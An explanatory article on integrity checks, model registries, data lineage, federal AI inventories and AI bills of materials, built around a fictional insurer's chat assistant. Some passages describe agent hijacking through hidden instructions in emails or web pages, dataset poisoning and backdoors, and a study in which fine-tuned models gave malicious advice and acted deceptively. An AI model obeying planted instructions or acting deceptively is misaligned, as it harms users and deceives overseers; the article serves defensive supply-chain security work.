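# Data and Model Inventories and Integrity Checks in Machine-Learning Supply Chains

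## What a machine-learning supply chain contains and where it can be altered

A machine-learning supply chain consists of the datasets, trained models, software and services that an organisation uses to build an AI system, and the parties that make, store and deliver them. Most organisations start from a model that somebody else trained and published, because training a large model from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing one. They usually get it from a model hub, a public site for downloading models and datasets. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

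Machine-learning systems depend on more software than is apparent. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts the dependencies of a representative stack of 48 open-source projects, which covers every job from collecting data to answering users. The projects declare 4,664 packages directly. Including the packages that those packages need brings the total to 11,508, which together with the projects' own code contain about 392 million lines. Nearly four-fifths of those lines are code that the operator did not choose.

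Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), co-signed by agencies in seven other countries, divides the machine-learning supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. For software, infrastructure and hardware, it mostly refers readers to ordinary security practice. Data and models need more explanation because a change to either can alter how the finished system behaves without causing an apparent fault.

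### One company's model, from download to customer

Larkfield, a fictional insurer, wants a chat assistant for its customers. Its engineers download an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can obtain. Several smaller files come with the weights: a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads; a configuration file, which describes the model's structure; and a chat template, a small program that formats a conversation as text for the model.

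The engineers then fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller dataset of web pages about insurance and Larkfield's own correspondence. They quantise the fine-tuned model, storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. They save it as a GGUF file, a format that holds weights and descriptive data together, and load that file onto the servers used to answer customers. Every file or set of files used or produced in this work is an artefact.

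| Step | Artefacts | Who controls them | What an intruder could change | What a careless colleague could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download the model | Weights, tokenizer, configuration file, chat template | The publisher, then the hub, then Larkfield | Swap files through a stolen hub account, or post a lookalike under a similar name | Fetch a stranger's copy, or a newer version than the one the team tested |
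| Collect web data | List of web addresses, page text, filter settings | Website owners, then Larkfield's data team | Rewrite a page before Larkfield fetches it, or buy a lapsed address on the list | Loosen a filter and let junk into the dataset |
| Prepare company records | Letters, chat logs, labels | Larkfield's staff and any labelling contractor | Insert or relabel records | Leave customers' personal details in the text |
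| Fine-tune | Training code, software libraries, settings, new weights | Larkfield's engineers, library maintainers, the cloud provider | Plant code in a library, or tamper with a training run | Start from the wrong base model, or overwrite an earlier result |
| Quantise | Conversion tool, GGUF file | The tool's maintainers, Larkfield's engineers | Replace the tool or its output | Cut precision too far, or pack an outdated chat template into the file |
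| Serve | Packaged server software, server settings, GGUF file | Larkfield's operations staff, the cloud provider | Replace the file on disk, or route customers to another model | Load last month's file, or edit the template on one server only |

Much of the risk of tampering lies inside the company. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) considers tampering on the way to or from the hub and at the hub itself, but also on the user's own storage, after a file has been downloaded and has passed any one-off check. As an example of interference by an insider, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern for interfering with a training process.

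Templates and configuration files deserve as much suspicion as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign only some artefacts, typically the weights or the packaged software, and treat these smaller files as code that anyone may edit. An intruder can then change the model's input without altering any signed file. Signing the whole release and checking all of it when it is used would prevent the attack in that paper, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

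### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Barker writes in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, an earlier edition of the US government's specification, that any change to the input will "with a very high probability" give a different result. A good hash function also makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same hash, so an intruder cannot craft a substitute that matches.

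A manifest extends this to many files by listing each one with its hash. Larkfield could write a manifest on the day it downloads the model and compare the files against it every time a server loads them. If the manifest is stored in the same folder as the weights, anyone who can replace the weights can also replace the manifest, and the comparison would then miss the change.

A hash tree (or Merkle tree, after its inventor) lets an engineer check one file in a very large collection, such as a dataset of a million web pages, without needing the hash of every other file. A program hashes every file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains. With four files A, B, C and D, there are two middle hashes, one covering A and B and one covering C and D, and the root covers both. To check C, the engineer hashes it, combines the result with the hash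 of D, combines that with the middle hash for A and B, and compares the outcome with the root. This check uses two hashes besides those she computes and the root. Each doubling of the collection adds one more, so a million files require about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the hashes in a full manifest. The engineer still has to get the root from a source she trusts.

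Public-key signatures supply that trust. The publisher holds two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and gives the other away. The publisher computes a signature from the private key and the hash of an artefact (or of a manifest, or the root of a tree), and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. Nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes. The person checking must still know that the public key belongs to the party named, and the private key must not have leaked. The name on a hub page is weaker evidence than a signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues point to 1,681 access tokens for Hugging Face accounts that researchers found exposed; a stranger with one of those tokens could upload a model under the account holder's name.

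A bare signature on a file also doesn't show whether the signer made the file, tested it, or merely approved it for internal use. An attestation makes this explicit. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of an open framework for securing software supply chains, defines an attestation as an authenticated statement about one or more artefacts. It consists of a subject, which identifies the artefact by its hash; a predicate, which contains information about the artefact; and a signature over both. At Larkfield, an attestation might read, "the training cluster produced the weights with this hash from the base model with that hash and the dataset with this root, using these settings". The signature establishes who made the statement, but not whether it is true.

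### Four questions about one file

People who say that they have "verified" a model may mean that they checked its integrity, authenticity, provenance or safety. Integrity means that the file has not changed since a stated moment, and a hash shows whether it has. Authenticity means that the file comes from the party named as its source, and a signature is evidence of this. Provenance is the evidence of where an artefact came from and how its makers produced it, which attestations provide. None of these tools directly tests safety, and in real cases an artefact that would have passed the relevant check was still harmful or unfit for its purpose.

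An intact file can be malicious from the start. In February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran hostile code on the machines that loaded them, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount. The hash of a downloaded copy would still have matched that of the uploaded file. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that hashes and signatures in general verify data against its source but do not detect changes made before publication.

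A model from a genuine publisher can still be vulnerable to attack. In 2025, CAISI, a centre at the US standards agency NIST, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for resistance to agent hijacking. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in an email, web page or other data that an AI agent reads, in order to divert the agent from its task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on leading US models. An authentic copy of R1-0528 would have had the same weakness. Newer open-weight models can be much more resistant. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in 2026, no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it, though it was less resistant than closed US models to attackers who kept adapting. Evaluators found these differences by attacking the models, and checking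 signatures would not have revealed them.

Malicious packages can carry valid provenance records, as an attack on ordinary software showed. On 11 May 2026 attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web-programming libraries, within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages had valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository, its release procedure and the machine service that ran it, because the attackers had got their code into the real build process and signed with its credentials. SLSA (2026) points out that a customer who insisted on the expected builder would have accepted the packages. A build service that met SLSA's stricter requirements, which isolate each build from the others and keep signing credentials out of its reach, would have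 blocked this route. But even an accurate record of what ran does not show whether its owner meant it to run. The best clue, which was not in the attestations, was that both runs that published the malicious packages had ended in failure. An alert on those failures could have exposed the attack within minutes.

In machine learning, a harder version of the problem can arise without an intruder. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code that the prompts hadn't asked for also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated subjects. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that came with a harmless educational reason. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect across model families and sizes, but its cause remains contested, according to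 *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Even if Larkfield had a complete and truthful record of such a training run, including every example in the dataset, it would have no reliable way to predict from that record that the assistant would give a customer dangerous medical advice.

The remaining option is testing. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes enforcing checks on signed claims about training and release, but acknowledges that subtle backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present) may need task-specific validation. Integrity checks are still useful here because a safety test is evidence about the exact file tested. If Larkfield tests one file and serves another, the result may not carry over, and comparing their hashes is the easiest way to confirm that the two files are the same.

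### Why methods from ordinary software transfer only in part

Most of these tools were developed for ordinary software, whose supply chain at first sight closely resembles that of machine learning. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training data to the outside components a program depends on, training code to source code, the training run to the build that turns source code into a finished program, and the trained model to that program. Cesarano and Monperrus accept much of this analogy but identify places where it fails.

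The most consequential difference from ordinary software is that training is not deterministic. A well-run software project can offer reproducible builds, in which the same source code in the same environment gives a bit-for-bit identical file. An outsider can then rebuild the program and compare hashes to detect tampering, without trusting the original builder. But two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give different weights. Part of the reason is that computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. Graphics processors do not always add in the same order, and the resulting differences compound over millions of training steps.

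An intruder who takes over a training cluster can produce backdoored weights that carry a valid attestation. An outsider who repeats the training on clean machines will get a different hash, but the hash would also differ if the original run had been honest, so the mismatch does not prove tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible". *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says only that random processes and hardware-specific optimisations complicate reproducible builds. The milder wording seems safer, since some of the variation comes from scheduling and library choices that a determined developer could hold constant, though training would be slower.

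Either way, hashes can still cover every step that repeats exactly, as Cesarano and Monperrus suggest, with attestations used only for the step that does not. At Larkfield, a second engineer could rerun the quantisation from the same weights with the same tool and settings, and expect to get the same file. The company would then have to rely on a signed account only for the fine-tuning run.

Models can also have several parents. A developer can merge two models by averaging their weights, or distil one by training a smaller model to imitate its answers. The smaller model then descends from both the larger model and the dataset used for the imitation. The chain of datasets and earlier models behind an artefact is its lineage. Cesarano and Monperrus seem to overstate the contrast with software when they say that each software artefact has a single parent and that existing attestation formats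 cannot represent more than one. Programs routinely combine many libraries, and SLSA's general model lets one attestation link to any number of related artefacts. Software's advantage is that package managers require a project to list what it needs. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reports from earlier research that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned pictures, included over a thousand images of child sexual abuse. Developers had trained several image generators on this dataset, among them Stable Diffusion. The Observatory's report recommended that developers retire the models trained on the dataset and, where feasible, stop distributing them. Nobody could do this automatically, because no software linked the dataset to the models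 derived from it.

The last difference is that nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights. Cesarano and Monperrus separate symbolic artefacts, such as training scripts and prompt templates, from trained ones. A reviewer can compare two versions of Larkfield's chat template line by line and see what an edit does, but if someone replaces the weights, the same comparison shows billions of changed numbers without explaining their effect. Mistakes are harder to notice for the same reason. Mismatched software parts tend to produce an error message, whereas a model quantised too far still gives fluent answers, and the first sign of trouble may be a rise in customer complaints.

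## How organisations keep track of their models and datasets

A file of weights doesn't show which datasets and earlier models went into it, so an organisation has to record this during development. Its inventory is its record of the models and datasets it holds or depends on. Part of that record is usually in a model registry, which stores models by name and version number along with facts about each one. Datasets often have a separate version-control system, and the list of what the organisation uses AI for may be a spreadsheet with no link to either.

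### What a registry entry holds

MLflow is a widely used open-source program for managing machine-learning work. If Larkfield's engineers registered their fine-tuned model under the name "customer-chat", MLflow would make it version 1 and give the next number to each later model with that name. MLflow's technical reference for a version's entry is *Class ModelRegistry.ModelVersion*. The table compares the entry's fields with the facts Larkfield would want about a model.

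| What Larkfield needs | Where MLflow keeps it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Dedicated fields | Two teams register the same model under different names |
| Hash of the files | No dedicated field; the team can add a tag (a free label) | Nobody adds the tag |
| Owner | The user who created the version | That person leaves the company |
| Parent model | No dedicated field; a tag or the description | Each engineer writes the parent's name differently |
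| Training run | Run ID | Blank for a model that somebody trained elsewhere |
| Datasets | In the record of the training run | The training code never declared them |
| Evaluation | Optional metrics | The team leaves them out |
| Approval | A tag, such as "validation_status: approved" | Someone without authority sets the tag |
| Place of deployment | An alias, such as "champion", for the version meant for customers | A server is still running an older version |

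The most serious gap for integrity is the lack of a hash field. The entry holds the address of the model's files, so it doesn't change if somebody overwrites them. A version marked "approved" would then point to untested weights. Larkfield can guard against this by making a manifest when it registers the model and storing the manifest's hash as a tag that few people can edit. MLflow describes role-based access control as a feature of managed services such as Databricks, so a company running the free version may have to set it up itself.

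Only training runs recorded on an MLflow server have a run ID, so the base model that Larkfield downloaded won't have one. The engineers should register it anyway, with the hub address, the exact revision and the hash of what they received, because every model they derive from it needs a parent entry to point to. Standard formats exist for passing such facts to customers. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues helped to write one of them, which they discuss in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025).

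Aliases make deployment convenient because servers load whichever version "champion" points to, and an engineer can change the model customers get by pointing the alias at a different version. But the alias shows only the current choice. If a customer complains in June about an answer from March, Larkfield needs a dated log of every change to the alias or, better, a server log showing which version was loaded at the time.

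### Tying a training run to exact data

Programmers track source code with Git, which saves versions of a project as commits. Git handles very large files poorly, so DVC, an open-source tool for versioning data, keeps the data in separate storage and puts a small placeholder file into Git. The placeholder gives the path, hash and size of the data and, for a folder, the number of files. The placeholder is stored with the training code, so one commit identifies both the code and the data. An engineer who wants last year's dataset checks out last year's commit, and DVC restores the files whose hashes match. lakeFS, another data-versioning system, also uses commits to preserve a dataset in one state.

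DVC can also describe training as a pipeline in which each step lists its input data, code, command and output. When Larkfield runs the fine-tuning step, DVC writes hashes of its inputs and outputs to a lock file, which the engineer commits. If she also copies the commit's identifier into the MLflow record of the run, anyone can trace version 7 of the chat model back to the exact letters and web pages used to train it.

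These hashes are better at detecting accidental changes than deliberate tampering. DVC supports only MD5, and researchers showed in 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. A dishonest data supplier could prepare clean and harmful versions of a file with the same MD5 hash, have Larkfield review the clean one, and later substitute the harmful one. A separate SHA-256 manifest would expose the swap. When DVC imports a file from a web address or a major cloud store, it records an ETag, a label that the remote server assigns. DVC therefore relies on that server to change the label when the file changes.

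MLflow's own dataset records are easier to adopt but less strict. Each contains a name, a source and a short fingerprint called a digest. For ordinary tables, MLflow computes the digest from the content. For a "metadata-only" dataset, which suits data too large or too sensitive to copy, it uses only the name, source and column structure, so every row could change without affecting the digest. For large evaluation sets, it computes the digest from a sample of rows. The digest in MLflow's example has eight hexadecimal characters, which allow about 4.3 billion values. That is enough to tell a team's versions apart, but an intruder with an ordinary computer could search for an altered dataset with the same digest. Databricks' *Log Inputs* warns that the recorded source may not reproduce the dataset exactly if someone transformed the data before logging it.

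### Data that keeps changing

Commits suit data that changes in steps, but Larkfield's correspondence grows every hour and the websites it collects change without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a data vendor can change how it cleans data, or a crawling service can change how it removes duplicates, without a new version number to alert the buyer. A change to Larkfield's own settings, such as a new rule for retrying failed downloads, can also change which pages reach the dataset, even when the websites and the training code stay the same.

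The simplest remedy is to copy the data into a fixed snapshot before each training run and commit that. If copying is too expensive, the organisation can record a position in the data instead. Some database formats number each state of a table, and MLflow can store that number with the run. For a stream of messages, the organisation can record the first and last message the run read. A recorded position is useful only while the system keeps the old data, which many companies delete on a schedule. If privacy law gives a customer the right to have her letters erased, Larkfield may need to remove them from old snapshots, whose hashes will then no longer match. The record should include the reason for the mismatch, or an auditor could mistake the deletion for tampering.

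Many assistants also look up documents in a collection while they answer. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a team can update this collection independently of the model. If Larkfield's assistant quotes last year's policy terms, the engineers won't be able to explain the mistake from the model's version number, and they will need to know what the document collection contained at the time.

### Two ways to capture lineage

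A company can capture lineage by declaration, where a person or script lists what went into a model. MLflow's dataset records work this way. In its introductory example, one line of code logs the dataset and later code trains the model, but nothing checks that both use the same data. If an engineer switches the training code to a newer table and forgets to update the logging line, the record will look orderly but be false.

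The alternative is to instrument the pipeline so that software automatically records each time it reads or writes data. Anyscale, a platform for running large computing jobs with the Ray framework, does this for every dataset that a program reads or writes through Ray's data functions. This method doesn't rely on people remembering to record what they used, but it misses any script that opens the file another way. Instrumentation can also record too much, because a job that opened a dataset to count its rows may look the same as one that trained a model on it.

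Larkfield would do best to collect both records and compare them. A dataset that appears in only one is worth asking the engineer about. Neither method covers what happened before the base model was downloaded, for which Larkfield has only what the publisher disclosed. Neither would stop an engineer from falsifying the record, which signed build records are meant to prevent.

### A recall at Larkfield

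Suppose Larkfield discovers that somebody had rewritten several pages in version 4 of its web-page dataset to give false advice about claims. By now the company has built more than the customer chat. Its lineage records, leaving out the raw inputs, look like this.

| Artefact | Made from | Service that runs it |
|---|---|---|
| chat v7 | Downloaded base model, web-pages v4, letters v2 | – |
| chat v7 GGUF | chat v7 | Customer chat |
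| sample-replies v1 (a dataset) | chat v7 | – |
| email v1 | Small downloaded model, sample-replies v1 | Email sorting |
| claims v1 | chat v7, claims-notes v1 | – |
| claims v1 GGUF | claims v1 | Claims desk |

The query starts from web-pages v4 and finds the one artefact made from it, chat v7. It then finds everything made from chat v7: the GGUF file, the sample replies and claims v1. The next round adds email v1 and claims v1 GGUF, and the round after that finds nothing new. Larkfield has six artefacts to examine and three services to consider switching off. A person working from memory would probably have overlooked the email sorter, because it was trained on the chat model's replies rather than on web pages.

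The query finds descendants, but they may not have inherited the fault, so Larkfield still has to test them. The result also depends on exact version numbers. If the entry for chat v7 had named only "web-pages", without a version number, Larkfield would have to suspect every model trained on any version of that dataset.

Suppose an engineer in the claims department made claims v1 but never registered it. Because that one row is missing, the same query leaves out the fine-tuned model, the file made from it and the service that uses that file. It returns only four artefacts and two services, with no sign that anything is missing, and the claims desk keeps running a model derived from the bad pages.

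A routine search for parents without entries of their own could have caught this gap, because the entry for the GGUF file still lists claims v1 as its parent. If the engineer had registered neither file, Larkfield would have had to look outside the registry to find the model.

### Finding models that nobody recorded

Larkfield's security team could start by searching the company's code for model hub addresses, AI providers' software libraries and functions that load models. This would find references in shared projects, but not experiments on somebody's laptop.

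Next the team could scan storage for files in common model formats, hash each one and look up the hash in the registry. A match means a known model is stored in an unexpected place. An unmatched file takes more work to identify. It could be a registered model that has been fine-tuned or quantised, which changes the hash, or it could be an outside model or Larkfield's own unregistered claims model. The file's metadata may name the base model, but whoever made the file could have written anything there.

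Hosted models don't store their weights on the company's disks. Network logs can show which machines contact AI providers, though encryption normally hides which model they use. Bills from cloud and AI providers show who rents graphics processors or pays for access to a model, and an accountant can read them without special software. The bills don't show free accounts or subscriptions that staff pay for themselves.

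AI inside a purchased product is even harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency (the IRS) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes one case. The IRS used a contractor, ID.me, to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials said they had not known that the service involved AI. GAO recommended searching existing contracts for AI-related words. IRS procurement officials replied that contracts tend to describe the result an agency wants and may never mention the technology, but an official who had tried such searches thought they were feasible. The IRS already owned contract software with AI-enabled text search and had listed it in its AI inventory. In May 2025 its procurement office still had no plans to use the software for this purpose, and thousands of contract documents remained unexamined.

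### How complete real inventories are

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, which gives outsiders an unusual chance to check one. Each entry describes a use case. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), defines this as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. The form has fields for the vendor's name and a description of the training data, but none for a model's version, files or hashes. At the IRS, one use case may cover several models and datasets. If a vendor announced that one release of its model was compromised, an agency could use its inventory to find the projects that named that vendor, but not to tell which of them ran that release.

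The latest edition, which OMB published on 14 April 2026, contains 3,611 use cases. About half of them (1,818) were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The growth since 2024 depends on the starting figure. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% from 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. That total is probably higher because agencies added entries after the first count.

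Some of the increase comes from better reporting. NASA's reported use cases rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the government-wide increase by Brookings' figures. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much, and that the new list included research projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

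The total also omits many uses by design. Agencies can report 20 common commercial uses, such as drafting documents and generating code, once for the whole agency instead of one by one, unless the use is high-impact. The intelligence agencies and the Defense Department don't take part. Defense officials told GAO that their department had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026.

Many inventory entries are incomplete. Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the risk-control information that OMB requires, and that most entries in the whole inventory gave no details of whether a contractor or the agency's own staff had developed the system. Earlier inventories had similar gaps. When GAO checked the inventories of 20 agencies for fiscal year 2022, only five had provided comprehensive information for every use case, and two had listed things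 that were not AI. By contrast, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory, though the inventory had little detail on how well the department's immigration enforcement tools performed.

Missing entries are harder to count than blank fields, and GAO's audit of the IRS is the most detailed attempt to find them. In June 2025 the IRS's internal inventory held 126 active use cases. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries, such as a missing status or no stated benefit. It also found tools that were not in the inventory, including several that criminal investigators used to gather online information for their cases. Criminal investigation officials said the earlier rules had been unclear about commercial tools, and they planned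 to add seven use cases. GAO looked for omissions by reading documents and interviewing staff, so it may have missed some.

Other tools reached the inventory late. The IRS had started 43 of its use cases before it published its first inventory in August 2022, but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, which first appeared in the inventory in June 2025. Officials attributed some of the delays to changing rules about what counted as AI. Working without an inventory could also lead to duplicated work. Before the IRS had one, a department began building a tool to analyse a tax form that another department's tool also covered. Its staff later said they might have saved the effort had they known of the other tool sooner.

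Keeping an inventory accurate takes staff. After cuts in 2025 removed more than three-quarters of the IRS team that oversaw AI, the agency suspended its reviews of inventory entries and accepted some that contained little more than a name, a contact and a department. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, years after the requirement began. Its officials told GAO they could not determine why the agency had not published one earlier, because documentation was lacking and the staff responsible had changed.

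## Bills of materials for AI systems

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, which the supplier hands over with the product. It gives customers the part of the supplier's records that they need. Suppose Larkfield licenses its chat assistant to Ashby, a fictional firm of insurance brokers. If somebody later finds a fault in the base model or one of the datasets, Ashby's engineers need to know whether their copy is affected. They can't search Larkfield's registry, but they can check the bill of materials.

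### What a software bill of materials leaves out

The bill of materials comes from manufacturing. A US government agency, the NTIA, formalised it for software in 2018, according to *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for bills of materials in AI. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the libraries in a program, the libraries that those libraries need, and so on. When researchers report a flaw in one version of a library, a company with an SBOM for every product can search for that version instead of writing to each supplier. If the lists are complete, it can also rule out the products that don't contain the library.

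In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries published *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaced the NTIA's 2021 description of what an SBOM should contain. It lists 17 data fields, ten of them new. Nine describe the SBOM document, including its author, date and signature. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hashing method and relationship to other components.

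These fields suit the software around Larkfield's model, such as the server program and its libraries. But CISA lets an SBOM exclude files that are not code, so it can omit weights and datasets. Ashby could receive an SBOM that satisfied every minimum element without learning which model it was running.

Adding the weights to the list wouldn't fully solve this, because CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. The assistant can run without the web pages used to train it, although they shaped its answers. CISA recognises that AI systems may need further elements and leaves those to other guidance.

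### The G7 minimum elements

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published guidance on bills of materials for AI in May 2026. The French agency's announcement, ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), describes it as practical guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such a document. The guidance develops an outline from the previous year, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It lists 50 elements in seven clusters, which supplement the general SBOM fields.

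| Cluster | Elements | What a supplier describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself: author, date, signature, the tool that produced it |
| System | 9 | The whole product: components, data flows, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, training methods, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's content, source, hash, sensitivity, licence |
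| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security | 4 | Protective controls, certifications, security policy, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results and operating measures such as uptime |

The elements are voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough by itself to improve security, and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The group considered adding an element for how autonomously a system acts, but decided against it for now.

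The most useful elements for integrity are the model's hash and the method used to compute it. The working group's example is a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". A supplier could therefore hash the weights and leave out the tokenizer, configuration file and chat template. Hashing a manifest of the whole release would cover them all.

The dataset hash is less well specified. It has no companion element for the hashing method, and the hash's length doesn't identify the method, since SHA-256 and several others all produce 32 bytes. The example given is a hash "over the dataset file", but many datasets consist of thousands of files. Two people who combined those files in different orders would get different hashes for the same data. Datasets also have no version or date element, although models and systems have both. Larkfield's recall depended on knowing that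 the bad pages were in version 4, so a supplier should put the version in the dataset's name or identifier.

Lineage has no element of its own and belongs under "model description", together with the model's abilities and limitations. A supplier could write "fine-tuned from a popular open model" there, which a person would understand but a program couldn't trace. The metadata cluster includes a dependency relationship that can record that one component is largely derived from another. If suppliers use it for models, their customers can trace lineage with software.

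Dataset provenance is broader, covering the sources, the creator, the collection method, the cleaning and labelling steps and, for synthetic data, the generation method. The guidance doesn't specify how much detail to give. It lists "web crawling" as an example of a collection method, but Ashby would need page addresses and download dates to investigate a tampered page.

A supplier without access to the model file should mark the hash as unknown, and it should mark the version as unknown if the model's producer didn't assign one. Leaving out the hash is reasonable for a company that uses a model through an online service and never receives the weights. But its customers then have no hash to compare, so they could not use one to detect whether the provider had replaced the model.

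Under CISA's general rules, an SBOM's author should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld, and customers may treat the document as incomplete if essential details are withheld. Ashby could negotiate for a hash that Larkfield was withholding, but if Larkfield didn't know the hash, Ashby would learn that its supplier couldn't check the model either.

### Two file formats

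The G7 list describes the information to record but does not specify a file format. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and the standards body Ecma International adopted version 1.7 in December 2025. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, introduced an AI profile and a Dataset profile, which are sets of fields for describing models and data.

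| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of type "machine-learning-model", with a structured model card attached | An AI profile with 20 fields, five of them required |
| Dataset | A data component, which the model card can refer to | A Dataset profile with 18 fields, six of them required |
| Lineage | A "pedigree" that lists ancestors | Named relationships, such as "trained on", between separate entries |
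| How somebody made it | A "formulation" section for declared or observed steps | Fields on training and data collection, plus a Build profile |
| Usual reason to choose it | Finding vulnerabilities, automation | Licences and provenance |

In CycloneDX, a document that describes a model is called a machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM). Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only the format's name and version at the top level, so an almost empty file can be valid. The SPDX group considered 103 candidate fields and deliberately required only a few that most real projects could supply. A valid file in either format may still omit most of what a customer wants to know.

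Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped write the SPDX profiles, checked them against the information the EU AI Act requires for registering high-risk systems and for registering some real-world tests. SPDX could represent 13 of the 14 items, but it had no explicit way to record which parties took part in testing. Practitioners they interviewed also wanted details of configuration and deployment, which the group postponed to version 3.1. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presented a test release with revised AI and Dataset profiles and 76 types of relationship, up from 59.

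Neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.6 handles integrity fully. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares both formats with a list of security fields and finds no clear counterpart in either for a signature over a model release or for one root hash covering a model's whole folder. It also lists SPDX as having no place for a hash of each file, which seems too harsh because an SPDX document can describe files individually and attach a hash to each.

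For most companies, the content of a bill of materials matters more than its format. Some products, including the model catalogue described in JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*, export both formats, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used one.

### An entry for Larkfield's assistant

A short CycloneDX document for the GGUF file that Ashby receives could look like this, with the hashes cut to a few characters:

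```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "customer-chat-7",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Larkfield" },
      "name": "customer-chat",
      "version": "7",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5b1e..." }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
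          "bom-ref": "base-model",
          "name": "example-lab/base-8b",
          "version": "9f3c..."
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "web-pages-4" }, { "ref": "letters-2" }]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "components": [
    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "web-pages-4",
      "name": "web-pages", "version": "4",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c07a..." }] },
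    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "letters-2",
      "name": "letters", "version": "2",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e418..." }] }
  ],
  "compositions": [
    { "aggregate": "unknown", "assemblies": ["base-model"] }
  ]
}
```

Ashby can hash the file it received and compare the result with the first hash. Because a GGUF file contains the chat template as well as the weights, the comparison covers both. The pedigree names the base model and the exact revision that Larkfield downloaded. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026) recommends using the hub's commit identifier as the version, since publishers don't always number their models as they do software. The two dataset references point to the entries under "components". In the last section, Larkfield states that it doesn't know what went into the base model.

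When Larkfield announces that version 4 of its web pages is bad, Ashby can search its bills of materials for that name and version and find the assistant at once. If the fault were in the base model's training data, the same search would find nothing. Because the last section contains the word "unknown", Ashby should not take that result as proof that the assistant is unaffected.

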